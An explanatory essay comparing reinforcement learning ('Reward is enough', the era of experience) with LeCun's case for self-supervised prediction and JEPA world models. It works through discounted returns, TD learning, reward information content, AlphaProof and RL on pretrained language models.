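# "Reward is enough", the era of experience, and LeCun's case for self-supervised learning

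## Learning from reward and learning by prediction

Reinforcement learning (RL) and self-supervised learning are two ways of training an AI system. In RL, the system acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward. In self-supervised learning, it learns to predict some parts of a large body of data from other parts, and nobody scores or labels the data. Many large systems use both, one after the other, but researchers disagree about which is the main source of intelligence. David Silver, Richard Sutton and their co-authors hold that intelligence and its abilities arise because they help to maximise reward. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, holds that most of intelligence comes from learning to predict the world by watching it, and that reward plays a small part. Each side published its view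 in 2021. Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), an essay by LeCun and his colleague Ishan Misra, came out on 4 March, and Silver, Singh and colleagues' *Reward is enough* (2021) went online on 24 May.

### Reward and return

RL divides the world into an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. Silver and colleagues count the agent's body, if it has one, as part of the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and outputs an action, such as a movement of an arm. The environment then produces the next observation and a reward, a single number that measures progress towards a goal. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed and done so far. Rewards can be very sparse. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi, received 0 on every move until the last, then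 +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

Since an action may pay off only much later, the agent has to maximise some total of rewards over time. A common choice is the discounted return:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose a kitchen robot is rewarded for cleanliness. It can wipe the counter now for a reward of 1, with no rewards after that. Or it can spend two steps filling the sink, for no reward, and wash the dishes on the third for a reward of 2. With γ = 0.9, wiping the counter is worth 1 and washing the dishes is worth 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, so the robot should wash the dishes. With γ = 0.5, washing the dishes is worth only 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so it should wipe the counter.

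The robot doesn't know these totals in advance, so it has to try things and learn to estimate the total future reward from each situation. This estimate is called a value function. One simple rule moves the estimate a fraction of the way towards each return the robot gets. If the estimate was 1.0, the return was 1.62 and the fraction is a tenth, the new estimate is 1.062. The policy gradually shifts towards actions that lead to high estimates, but it still includes some random choices, because a robot that always took the action that looked best might never find out about the dishes.

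The reward scores only the action that the agent took, so a robot that wiped the counter has learned nothing about the sink. When the reward comes late, the agent also has to work out which earlier actions earned it. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation in the journal *Daedalus*, LeCun similarly says that in RL you play a full game before you know whether a sequence of moves was good, and that the method works by passing that result back to the individual moves.

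### Prediction as a training signal

Self-supervised learning needs no actions or reward. A neural network can learn this way by filling in words that have been hidden from a sentence. LeCun and Misra use the example "The (blank) chases the (blank) in the savanna". To fill in the blanks well, the network has to learn that lions and cheetahs chase antelope on the savanna, while cats chase mice in the kitchen. The original text contains the right answers, so nobody has to write labels.

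The network outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. For words the usual loss is

L = −log p(the word that was really there).

If the network gave "lion" a probability of 0.6 and the hidden word is "lion", the loss is about 0.5 (using natural logarithms). If the hidden word is instead "cheetah", which the network gave a probability of 0.3, the loss is 1.2. For a word given a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9. After each batch of examples, the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) slightly to lower the loss. Predicting the next word works the same way, except that the hidden word is always the one that follows the text so far. Next-word prediction is the main task in the pretraining of large language models.

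A model can be trained on video in the same way, by hiding the later frames and having it predict them from the earlier ones. The obvious loss is the squared difference between the predicted and real pixels, but this causes problems that predicting words avoids, as explained below.

### Common sense as dark matter

LeCun puts prediction first because of his view of where common sense comes from. He and Misra propose, as a working hypothesis, that common sense is generalised knowledge about how the world works, that it makes up the bulk of intelligence in people and animals, and that babies acquire it largely by observation. They call it the dark matter of AI. A small child who has seen a few drawings of cows can recognise any cow, whereas a network trained on labelled photographs needs many examples and may still miss a cow lying on a beach. People learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice.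 LeCun and Misra's explanation is that the child and the new driver already have years of background knowledge, and they consider self-supervised learning one of the most promising ways to give a machine something similar.

LeCun (2022) adds evidence from infancy in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, the position paper that sets out his full programme. Babies seem to understand that hidden objects still exist before they understand gravity and inertia, and they learn much of this when they can do little except look.

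That evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't clearly separate learning by watching from learning by acting. The age at which a concept appears doesn't prove how the child acquired it, and a learner driver has spent about seventeen years moving around and handling things as well as looking at them. In the *Daedalus* conversation, LeCun gives his favourite illustration, eight-month-olds in highchairs who throw toy after toy on the floor to see it fall, and he calls this an experiment. It is certainly learning by prediction, since the child is checking an expectation, but it also involves action. LeCun and Misra also allow for learning by acting, since they describe people forming hypotheses by trial and error later in life. The claim is therefore about how much of learning comes from watching and how much from acting, which is hard to measure.

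### The cake

LeCun gave the best-known version of the claim at the 2016 NIPS conference, a leading machine learning meeting, where he compared intelligence to a cake. Unsupervised learning is the bulk of the cake, supervised learning (learning from examples that people have labelled) is the icing, and RL is the cherry. In 2019, he changed "unsupervised" to "self-supervised", according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019). He and Misra later explained that the older word is misleading because the method uses far more feedback than supervised learning or RL.

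The proportions refer to information per training example. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) put prediction at millions of bits per sample, supervised learning at 10 to 10,000 bits, and RL at a few bits for some samples. Simple examples are roughly consistent with these figures. A game's result, win or loss, is one bit, a label that picks one category out of a thousand is about ten, and a small colour video frame of 256 by 256 pixels, at 24 bits a pixel, holds about 1.6 million. A large network has many parameters to set, and LeCun argues that the more a task requires the network to predict, the larger the network it can train.

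A reader might reasonably object to putting too much weight on the millions of bits. Most of the bits in a video frame record things like the grain of a carpet, which no one needs to predict.

LeCun later proposed a design that deliberately discards such bits. The raw count therefore overstates the gap between prediction and reward, though by how much is unclear.

RL researchers responded with their own version of the cake. DeepMind's was covered in cherries, to show that an agent can receive many rewards. Pieter Abbeel of UC Berkeley showed the picture at NIPS in 2017 and supported the point with a technique called Hindsight Experience Replay. When an agent aims for one result and gets another, the technique treats the actual result as if it had been the goal, so a failed attempt still produces a useful reward. This gives the agent much more reward to learn from, at least in tasks that allow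 such relabeling.

### Why video is harder than text

LeCun had expected prediction to succeed first on video. He told Manyika that he had worked on video prediction for at least ten years before language models arrived, because he believed that "if we can do video, we can do everything". He was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text, and he now says video is much harder.

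The difference is in how a network can represent uncertainty. If the next word might be "lion" or "cheetah", the network can give each a probability, because the vocabulary is a finite list. Nobody can list all the frames that might follow a video clip. A network that must output a single frame minimizes its expected squared error by predicting the average of the possible frames. If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), a guess of 0 or 1 has an expected loss of 0.5, while a guess of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25. The network therefore learns to predict grey, even though the pixel will be either black or white, and this averaging makes the whole frame blurry.

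This argument doesn't apply to a generative model that generates one possible future at a time, because such a model has no need to average them. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, lists several systems that simulate games such as Minecraft by generating their frames. The remaining objection is that predicting pixels wastes effort. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a field, where a model that predicts pixels has to predict the position of every blade of grass, even though only the path of one moving object may matter.

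LeCun's remedy is to predict a summary of the future instead of the future itself. He compares this to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure of a gas to its temperature and volume and ignores the position and speed of individual molecules. By the 2026 conversation, this idea had become central to his thesis. He thinks the root of science, and arguably of intelligence, is finding which information helps prediction and dropping what no one can predict.

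### How a JEPA works

The design that carries out this idea is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. LeCun describes it with a clip of a car approaching a fork in the road. Call the clip x and its continuation y. One encoder, a neural network, turns x into a list of numbers, sₓ, and a second encoder turns y into another list, s_y. Such a list is a representation, or embedding. Ideally it holds the car's position, direction and speed and leaves out the trees beside the road. A third network, the predictor, tries to compute s_y from sₓ. The error is

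D(s_y, Pred(sₓ, z)),

where D measures distance. The extra input z, the latent variable, stands for whatever x leaves open. In this case z = 0 could mean that the car goes left and z = 1 that it goes right, so the model can represent two sharp futures without averaging them.

The model in Maes and colleagues is about the simplest working case. It drops z, uses one encoder for all frames, and also gives the predictor the action taken at each step:

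s_t = Enc(frame_t)
ŝ_{t+1} = Pred(s_t, action_t)
prediction loss = ‖ŝ_{t+1} − s_{t+1}‖²

If the predictor outputs (0.3, 0.7) and the encoder turns the real next frame into (0.2, 0.9), the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Training adjusts both networks together to reduce the loss.

A JEPA can reach zero loss without its representations containing anything about the world. If the encoder turns every frame into the same list of numbers, say all zeros, the predictor can output zeros too. Researchers call this collapse. It can't happen this way in a pixel predictor, because the real frame is a fixed target, but a JEPA learns its own target. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes complete collapse, where all inputs get nearly the same embedding, from dimensional collapse, where the embeddings vary along only some of the available directions.

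Much of the work on JEPAs has gone into preventing this. Contrastive methods show the network mismatched pairs and push their representations apart, but the number of pairs they need may grow exponentially with the length of the representation. LeCun prefers to add a loss term that penalizes uninformative representations. One such method, VICReg, keeps the variance of each number in the representation above a threshold and reduces the correlations between them, so that the numbers vary between inputs and do not repeat one another.

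V-JEPA 2, the largest video model in this group, uses another device. Assran and colleagues trained it on more than a million hours of video by hiding patches of each clip and predicting their representations. The targets come from a second encoder, whose parameters are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's. Training doesn't adjust the second encoder directly to reduce the error. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) had already used such an averaged encoder for still images. The averaged encoder works in practice, but little theory explains why. Scale has helped modestly. Going from 2 million to 22 million videos raised V-JEPA 2's average accuracy on six image and video classification tasks by one percentage point. All the improvements together, including a larger network and longer training, raised it by four points, to 88.2%.

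Balestriero and LeCun call earlier JEPA training brittle and compare the search for safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole. They replace those safeguards with a single extra term in the loss, which pushes the embeddings, taken together, towards a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. To check the shape, the method projects the cloud onto many random lines and tests whether the points on each line follow a bell curve. A collapsed encoder fails this test because all its points land on the same spot. Maes and colleagues use this term with 1,024 lines. Their loss has one setting to tune, compared with six in the closest earlier method. Their model has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. These results are good evidence that the method is stable at small scale, but they don't show how it would behave at the size of a language model.

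Their model also shows that a predictor can guide action without being trained on reward. The researchers supply a picture of the desired result, which the encoder turns into an embedding. A search procedure then tries many sequences of actions inside the model, keeps those whose predicted end state is closest to the goal, and samples new sequences near them. The agent carries out the first few actions, looks again and replans, because prediction errors build up over long sequences.

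However, a person supplies the goal picture. Prediction alone gives no reason to prefer one future to another. *Reward is Enough*, a set of McGill University lecture slides based on Silver and colleagues' paper, makes this objection, stating that unsupervised learning "provides no goal for action selection". LeCun's full design addresses it with a cost module, a separate part of the agent that scores predicted states of the world and so determines what the agent seeks or avoids.

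## Whether reward alone can produce intelligence

Reward gives an agent a way to prefer one future to another. In "Reward is enough", Silver and colleagues argue that an agent that pursues reward well enough will also acquire perception, memory, language and other abilities, because it needs them to get the reward.

### The argument from rich environments

Silver and colleagues take intelligence to be a flexible ability to achieve goals, and they represent a goal as a total of rewards. The natural world is so complicated that achieving almost any goal in it takes many abilities. An agent that maximises its reward there must therefore have those abilities, even if nobody designed the reward to teach them. A squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about the hiding place.

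The reward can be very simple. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. It needs to tell pebbles from other objects and pick them up. To collect more, it has to find pebble beaches and understand how waves and tides move the pebbles. It might then persuade people to help, use vehicles, quarry stone and shape new pebbles, or build a company. The agent would need to do much of this for other rewards too, so Silver and colleagues expect the route to general intelligence to depend little on the choice of reward.

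"Reward is enough" uses Go as its main real example. Researchers had worked separately on openings, shape, tactics and endgames, each with its own objective, and had found it hard to combine the results. AlphaZero was trained only to win, and it learned all of these together.

The argument in "Reward is enough" depends heavily on the word "maximise". Bacteria reproduce very successfully in the same world as people without talking or using tools, so a rich world doesn't produce these abilities in everything that does well in it. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles could spend its whole life picking up forty an hour on one beach. The best possible collector would probably be very intelligent, but it doesn't follow that a learning agent would become that collector.

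### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Silver and colleagues partly allow for this gap, because they separate three claims.

- The reward hypothesis, which is older than their paper, is that rewards can represent every goal.
- The reward-is-enough hypothesis is that intelligence and its abilities arise in the service of maximising reward. This is stronger than saying that a suitable reward exists for each behaviour. A designer can obviously get grammatical sentences by rewarding grammatical sentences. The hypothesis is that grammar would also appear in an agent that gets rewards only for food and has to negotiate for it.
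- The trial-and-error conjecture is that powerful RL agents in complex environments will acquire these abilities in practice.

The conjecture could be false even if both hypotheses are true. Perhaps the best pebble collector would need language, but a trial-and-error learner would need a billion years to discover it. Silver and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency, which is how little experience an agent needs to learn. They also accept that some artificial environments would defeat a learner. Their evidence for the conjecture comes from board games, Atari games and robotic grasping, which they acknowledge are far narrower than the natural world.

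### Prediction alone and recorded data alone

Silver and colleagues also consider alternatives to reward. They reject prediction alone because it gives no principle for choosing actions, and LeCun agrees.

The case against fixed datasets in "Reward is enough" is more contestable. The paper argues that recorded data is enough only for problems that the data already largely solves. For example, a large set of recordings of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that acts can test its knowledge where it is weakest and find behaviour that nobody recorded.

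This argument works well against imitation, since a system that copies squirrels will collect nuts like a squirrel. It is weaker against a system that learns how objects move and then plans. Such a system might invent a harvester from recordings that contain none, just as an engineer can design a machine that nobody has built. Silver and colleagues reply that generalising from recorded data will always be imperfect in a complex environment. That is surely right, but an agent's own experience is incomplete too. LeCun also gives action some role, since he expects the quality of a world model to depend greatly on the variety of what it observes, and he suggests building in curiosity so that the agent seeks out new situations.

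### How much a reward can teach

LeCun's 2022 position paper has a section called "Reward is not enough". Its main objection is that "scalar rewards provide low-information feedback to a learning system", so an agent that learns only from them needs a very large number of trials.

A game of Go might last 200 moves. If the agent wins half its games, each result carries one bit of information, or 0.005 bits per move. If it wins 90% of them, the average result carries only about 0.47 bits, because the agent could mostly have guessed it. When a network predicts text, each word carries −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network gave that word. An untrained network that guesses evenly among 50,000 words gets about 15.6 bits per word, or 3,100 bits from 200 words. A trained network that gives each correct word a probability of 0.1 still gets 3.3 bits per word, or about 660 from 200 words.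 Two hundred of the small video frames described earlier hold more than 300 million bits.

More frequent rewards don't close the gap between the amount of data in rewards and in sensory input. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes LeCun's estimate that the optic nerve carries about one megabyte per second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has spent 16,000 hours awake has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. If the child had received a one-byte reward every second, the rewards would total about 58 million bytes, or one-millionth of the visual data.

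These counts don't measure how useful each bit is. The result of a game is directly relevant to the agent's goal, while an hour of video might not be relevant at all. But setting a large network's parameters from one bit per game is still slow.

LeCun distinguishes model-free RL, which learns a policy or value function without learning to predict the environment, from model-based RL, which also learns a world model and uses it to plan. He agrees that model-based RL could be much more efficient. But if the world model learns by predicting observations, prediction sets most of the system's parameters, and reward has a relatively minor role. He made the same point about Silver in ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun* (2022). People who say that reward is enough are "not wrong", he said, but the steps needed to make RL efficient would reduce it to the cherry on the cake.

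### Temporal-difference learning

RL researchers have had an answer to the problem of rare rewards since well before this dispute. Sutton's temporal-difference (TD) learning updates the value function after every step, without waiting for the final result:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimated value of the current situation, s′ is the next situation, R is the reward received in moving to it, γ is the discount factor, and α sets the size of the update. The quantity in brackets, the TD error, measures how much better or worse things look than they did one step earlier.

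A chess program might get a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, with γ = 1, so that the value of a position is the program's estimated chance of winning. Suppose that estimate is 0.5 before the program captures a piece and 0.7 after. The capture itself earns no reward, so the TD error is 0 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. With α = 0.1, the estimate for the earlier position rises to 0.52, and the program also uses the error to make the capture more likely in similar positions. Sutton gave the example of capturing pieces in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He applied the same idea to a founder who waits ten years for a start-up to pay off. Progress raises the founder's estimated chance of success, and that rise rewards the step that caused it.

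This produces a learning signal at every step, but the signal doesn't always contain new information about winning. Suppose the program starts with an estimate of 0.5 for every position and stores each estimate separately. In its first win, every TD error before the last move is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Only the last position changes, to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. If the next game goes through the same last two positions, the earlier one rises to 0.505. The result affects one earlier position with each such game. A neural network speeds this up by sharing what it learns between similar positions, but what the program knows about winning still comes from the results of games.

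TD learning answers the objection that rewards come too late, but only partly answers the objection that they carry too little information. Silver and colleagues add that an agent can learn from other signals too. It can predict its observations and plan with those predictions, or watch other agents. When Patel asked Sutton whether TD learning could take in enough information, he replied, "We don't just learn from the reward," and added, "We learn from all the data." Sutton's agent has a policy, a value function, a perception component and a model of what will happen after each action. He said that this model is "not learned from reward", and that reward is a small but crucial part of what it predicts.

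That is very close to LeCun's position. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Steven Byrnes describes a similar division in the brain, arguing that low-level sensory processing seems to learn purely by prediction, with RL not directly involved.

### Planning with a known cost

LeCun also objects to how RL agents find good actions. In most RL, the environment returns the reward, and the agent doesn't know the function that produces it. LeCun wants to put that function inside the agent and make it differentiable, so that the agent can calculate how a small change in the predicted state would change the reward.

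LeCun's cost module adds two terms. The first is the intrinsic cost, which the designer fixes and which measures things like pain or a low battery. The second comes from a critic, a network that learns to predict future intrinsic costs. Like the small JEPA described earlier, the agent plans inside its world model and then replans, but it doesn't have to sample many action sequences. It can add up the predicted costs of one sequence and use their gradients to adjust the actions.

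Suppose a robot's hand is at 0 and its target is at 3. The world model predicts that a push of size a moves the hand to position a, and the cost is (a − 3)². The agent first considers a = 1, which has a cost of 4. The slope of the cost at that point is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4, so a slightly stronger push would lower the cost. Increasing a by a quarter of the slope's size gives a = 2, with a cost of 1. A second adjustment, still made before the hand moves, gives a = 2.5, with a cost of 0.25.

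An RL agent without a model would push with a = 1 and receive a reward of −4. From that reward alone, it couldn't tell whether to push harder or more gently. It could try a = 1.1, receive −3.61, and infer that harder is better. If an action consisted of 100 numbers, testing them one at a time would take 100 extra trials, whereas the slopes give all 100 directions in one calculation. LeCun calls such real-world trials slow and potentially dangerous.

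The example favors the planner, because its world model is perfect and its cost is easy to write down. Nobody has a formula for whether a kitchen is clean enough for its owner, but an RL agent can learn from the owner's ratings instead. Slopes also help much less when the choices are discrete or the cost jumps, and LeCun says his agent may then need other search methods.

LeCun's design also overlaps with RL. He compares the training of his critic to an existing RL method and notes that an RL critic already gives a differentiable approximation of future reward. A model-based RL agent that learned to predict its rewards could also plan by following gradients, so the advantage of planning in a model isn't unique to LeCun's design. His more distinctive choice is to build the objective in, so the agent doesn't have to discover it by acting.

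### What infants do

LeCun and Sutton both argue from how infants learn, but their descriptions sound incompatible. LeCun sees babies learning mostly by watching. Sutton told Patel that he sees them "just trying things", waving their hands and moving their eyes, without anyone giving them examples of the correct muscle movements. He also said that imitation isn't a basic process of animal learning and that supervised learning doesn't happen in nature.

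Patel objected that people learn some skills by copying. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of seal hunting in the Arctic, which has too many steps for one person to work out. Sutton accepted the account but called copying a small addition to trial and error and prediction. He thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. A reader commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* pointed out that they disagreed largely because Patel was thinking about science and engineering while Sutton was thinking about infants.

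Sutton's argument is strong against the idea that infants learn mainly by copying demonstrated actions. It is much weaker against LeCun's position, which is about prediction, because Sutton also counts prediction as a basic kind of animal learning. They differ over how much the infant's own actions matter, but that difference depends on what counts as an action. When a baby turns its eyes towards a rolling ball, LeCun would say it is observing, while Sutton would say it is trying something. LeCun also told ZDNET that action is essential, and claimed only that most learning is observational. Testing that claim would require varying how much infants can act while keeping what they see the same.

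### Whether the hypothesis could be false

The data scientist Herbert Roitblat argued in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the reward-is-enough hypothesis is circular. On his reading, Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to maximise reward and then use reward maximisation to explain intelligence. He compares this to the bachelor's explanation in Molière's play that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

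The broadest version of the hypothesis can fairly be called trivial. If intelligence means achieving goals, and rewards represent goals, then intelligence serves reward almost by definition. "Reward is enough" also accepts that, in principle, a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour. An observer could therefore describe almost anything an animal does as maximising some reward.

But we can recognise memory or language without mentioning reward, and it isn't true by definition that an agent rewarded only for collecting pebbles would develop them. One could test this by training such an agent, but a failure would be hard to interpret, since a defender could always say that the environment was too simple or the agent too weak. The McGill University slides describe the paper as a thought experiment about whether reward could serve as a single, overarching way to formulate the problem.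 That description seems about right for the hypothesis. The conjecture about trial-and-error learners is easier to test once someone specifies an environment and an amount of experience.

### Whether one number can carry several goals

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that an agent could develop knowledge, learning and imitation by maximising a single reward. They doubt that a single reward is enough for the fuller forms of social intelligence, language and generalisation, which involve conflicting objectives. They would instead give the agent a vector of rewards, with a separate number for each objective.

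Silver and colleagues say that one reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that some good compromises can't win under any weighting. Suppose a self-driving car scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort on route A, 0 and 10 on route B, and 4 and 4 on route C. With weight w on speed and 1 − w on comfort, the routes score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of A and B always scores 5 or more, so the car never chooses C, even if its passenger wants a balance.

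For a single choice, a different formula solves this. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, A and B get 0 and C gets 4. A series of choices is harder. Suppose the car takes A one day and B the next. Its totals are 10 and 10, which is well balanced, but its daily rewards add up to 0. The designer could instead base one reward on the totals at the end, but the agent would then have to keep track of them and would be rewarded less often. So one number can often represent a balance between goals, but this may make learning harder. In principle, however, no single number can represent the ranking if any gain in safety, however tiny, must outweigh every gain in speed, and both vary continuously.

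Vamplew and colleagues also point out that an agent that sees only the combined reward can't adapt quickly when its goals change, while one that learns about speed and comfort separately can apply new weights to them. They compare this to animals, which value food more when hungry and water more when thirsty. A single reward could also depend on hunger and thirst, so this doesn't rule out Silver and colleagues' view, but it does suggest that keeping the parts of the reward separate is useful.

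Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution's selection for reproduction produced animals with many drives. However, they think an artificial agent that maximises one reward would have to modify its own structure to develop separate internal rewards in a similar way, and that it is more practical for designers to supply them. That is a good engineering argument, but it doesn't show that one reward is insufficient in principle. It also bears on LeCun's design, which combines several cost terms into a weighted sum. His agent can change the weights as its task changes, so it should adapt more easily, but any fixed set of weights would still miss route C.

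### What "enough" means

Much of the dispute depends on what "enough" means. It could mean that reward is the objective that explains why an agent has its abilities. LeCun's agent roughly fits this, since it tries to minimise its average cost, and LeCun describes a cost as a negative reward. The reward-is-enough hypothesis doesn't depend on how the agent learns, so an agent that learned almost everything by prediction could still be an example of it.

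"Enough" could also mean that reward supplies the information that the agent learns. LeCun and Sutton both deny this, and the argument in "Reward is enough" doesn't depend on it. On this reading, "Reward is not enough" is correct but refutes a claim that Silver and colleagues didn't make.

The two sides still disagree about what should shape an agent's representation of the world. A JEPA is trained to keep what it can predict, which isn't always what matters. A crocodile may look much like a log and lie just as still, so a JEPA may not learn to tell them apart. "Reward is enough" notes that the harm from misidentifying a crocodile depends on whether the agent is walking or swimming, and reward can teach an agent which mistakes are serious. But a representation shaped by one reward may leave out what the next task requires, so the argument about changing goals favours LeCun on this point.

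Sutton and LeCun also disagree about where the data should come from. Sutton wants the agent to build its world model from what happens when it acts, and to keep revising the model throughout its life. LeCun wants most of the model to come from watching, so that the agent needs few expensive or dangerous trials. Silver and colleagues' conjecture about trial-and-error learners remains open under either meaning of "enough", because it depends on how much experience such learners need and whether anyone can supply it.

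## Learning from experience instead of human data

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton want agents to act in the digital and physical worlds for months or years and learn from what happens. Today's language models learn mainly from human data, which includes text, expert examples and people's ratings of the models' answers. Silver and Sutton think relying on human data limits what the models can do.

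"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that developers have used most of the high-quality human data or soon will. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix … is 'a big mistake'* (2026) cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that developers will use up the public stock of human text, about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), between 2026 and 2032. The paper also argues that human data can't contain discoveries people haven't made yet, such as mathematical proofs nobody has found.

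If the supply argument is right, developers need more data, but they don't necessarily need RL. In the slides for a September talk, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, LeCun (2025) estimates that a large language model trains on about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text, slightly less data than a four-year-old has taken in through the eyes. People upload about as many hours of video to YouTube every half hour as the child has been awake. So even if text runs out, there is still plenty of video that models could learn to predict.

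### A health assistant in four parts

Silver and Sutton's proposal has four parts: long streams of experience, actions in the world, grounded rewards, and reasoning that isn't confined to human terms. One of their examples, a health assistant, can illustrate all four.

Most language models treat a conversation as a separate episode and carry little over to the next one. The health assistant would instead track its user's sleep, exercise and diet for months through a wearable device and change its advice as trends appeared. It could also recommend something unpleasant this week that benefits the user six months later, because its goal would extend that far.

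Silver and Sutton want agents to act as well as talk, either by operating computers through the same screens that people use or by running code and calling other programs directly. Their example is a scientific agent that controls a telescope or a laboratory arm. A health assistant might move the user's alarm and then check whether the user slept longer.

Its reward would come from measurements such as resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity. Suppose a doctor scores two exercise plans before anyone tries them, giving plan A 8 out of 10 and plan B 5. The user then tries each for a month, and resting heart rate falls by one beat per minute on A and four on B. An assistant trained on the doctor's scores learns to recommend A, while one rewarded for the fall in heart rate learns to recommend B. Silver and Sutton call scores like the doctor's prejudgement, and argue that an agent trained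 on them can't discover a strategy that the scorer undervalues. People can still provide grounded rewards if they judge results, for example by reporting whether a cake tasted good rather than rating its recipe.

The last part is about how the assistant thinks. Current reasoning models write out their steps in human language. Silver and Sutton doubt that this is the best medium for thought, and they expect agents to find others. They also worry that agents will inherit people's mistakes. An agent that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and only interaction with the world could have corrected it.

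They suggest a world model as one way to provide that contact. Before recommending a local gym or a health podcast, the assistant would predict how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep, and what reward would follow. It would use these predictions to choose, and later correct the model where they were wrong.

LeCun's proposal is almost the same. In his slides, he advises researchers to abandon RL in favour of model-predictive control, in which an agent plans with a model, acts and then replans. He would use RL only to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome. If the assistant predicts that the gym will lower the user's heart rate by three beats per minute and it doesn't change, the assistant should revise its model under either proposal. The two sides still disagree, largely about how often such predictions will fail. If an agent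 can learn an accurate world model by watching before it acts, failures will be rare and it will seldom need RL.

### AlphaProof

Silver and Sutton's main evidence is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems. They report that it started from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more through RL.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how AlphaProof works. Its environment is Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The state lists what the proof has established and what remains to be shown. An action is a tactic, a short command that moves the proof forward by one logical step. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. If a proof splits into two parts that need three and five more tactics, the return is −5, the score of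 the longer part. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates the return, and a tree search uses both to decide which lines of proof to explore.

Before RL, AlphaProof's network learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then to imitate about 300,000 individual steps from human proofs. RL needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so Hubert and colleagues used a language model to turn about a million ordinary maths problems into 80 million Lean statements. Even a mistranslated problem was useful, since AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. The main RL phase took the equivalent of about 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

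After RL, AlphaProof's final network solved about 30% of a set of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 search simulations per problem. Versions from earlier in the RL phase couldn't reach that level even with vastly more search. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained on variants of each problem, which raised its success rate by another 15 percentage points on two benchmarks. At the 2024 Olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems after days of computation. Together with a separate geometry system, it earned a silver medallist's score.

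AlphaProof is strong evidence that a system can learn from its own experience when a computer can check the results. It is weaker evidence against the need for human data, because its training followed the order of LeCun's cake: prediction, then human examples, then RL. Its experience was also unusually easy to collect. A health assistant that waited a month for each result would collect only 12 million results a year from a million users, and they would be noisy because illness and stress also change heart rate.

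Silver has since founded a lab, Ineffable Intelligence, that will test a more radical version of the idea. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, a page by Sequoia Capital, one of the lab's investors, describes the lab's method as RL with no pretraining and no human data. If that works, it will show that general ability doesn't require human text. It would be weaker evidence against LeCun's case for self-supervised learning, since such an agent might still learn most of what it knows by predicting its own observations.

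### What RL adds to a pretrained model

Researchers also apply RL to ordinary language models. A program checks the model's final answer to a maths problem, or runs its code against tests, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way straight after pretraining, without first training it on worked solutions. Silver and Sutton quote DeepSeek's conclusion that a model given the right incentives "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies".

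*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such strategies are new. It compared models before and after RL on maths, coding and visual problems, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries.

Whether a model scores higher before or after RL can depend on k. Suppose a pretrained model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems on any try. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is over 99%, because 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.994. After RL, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second, so its pass@1 rises to 45% while its pass@256 falls to 50%.

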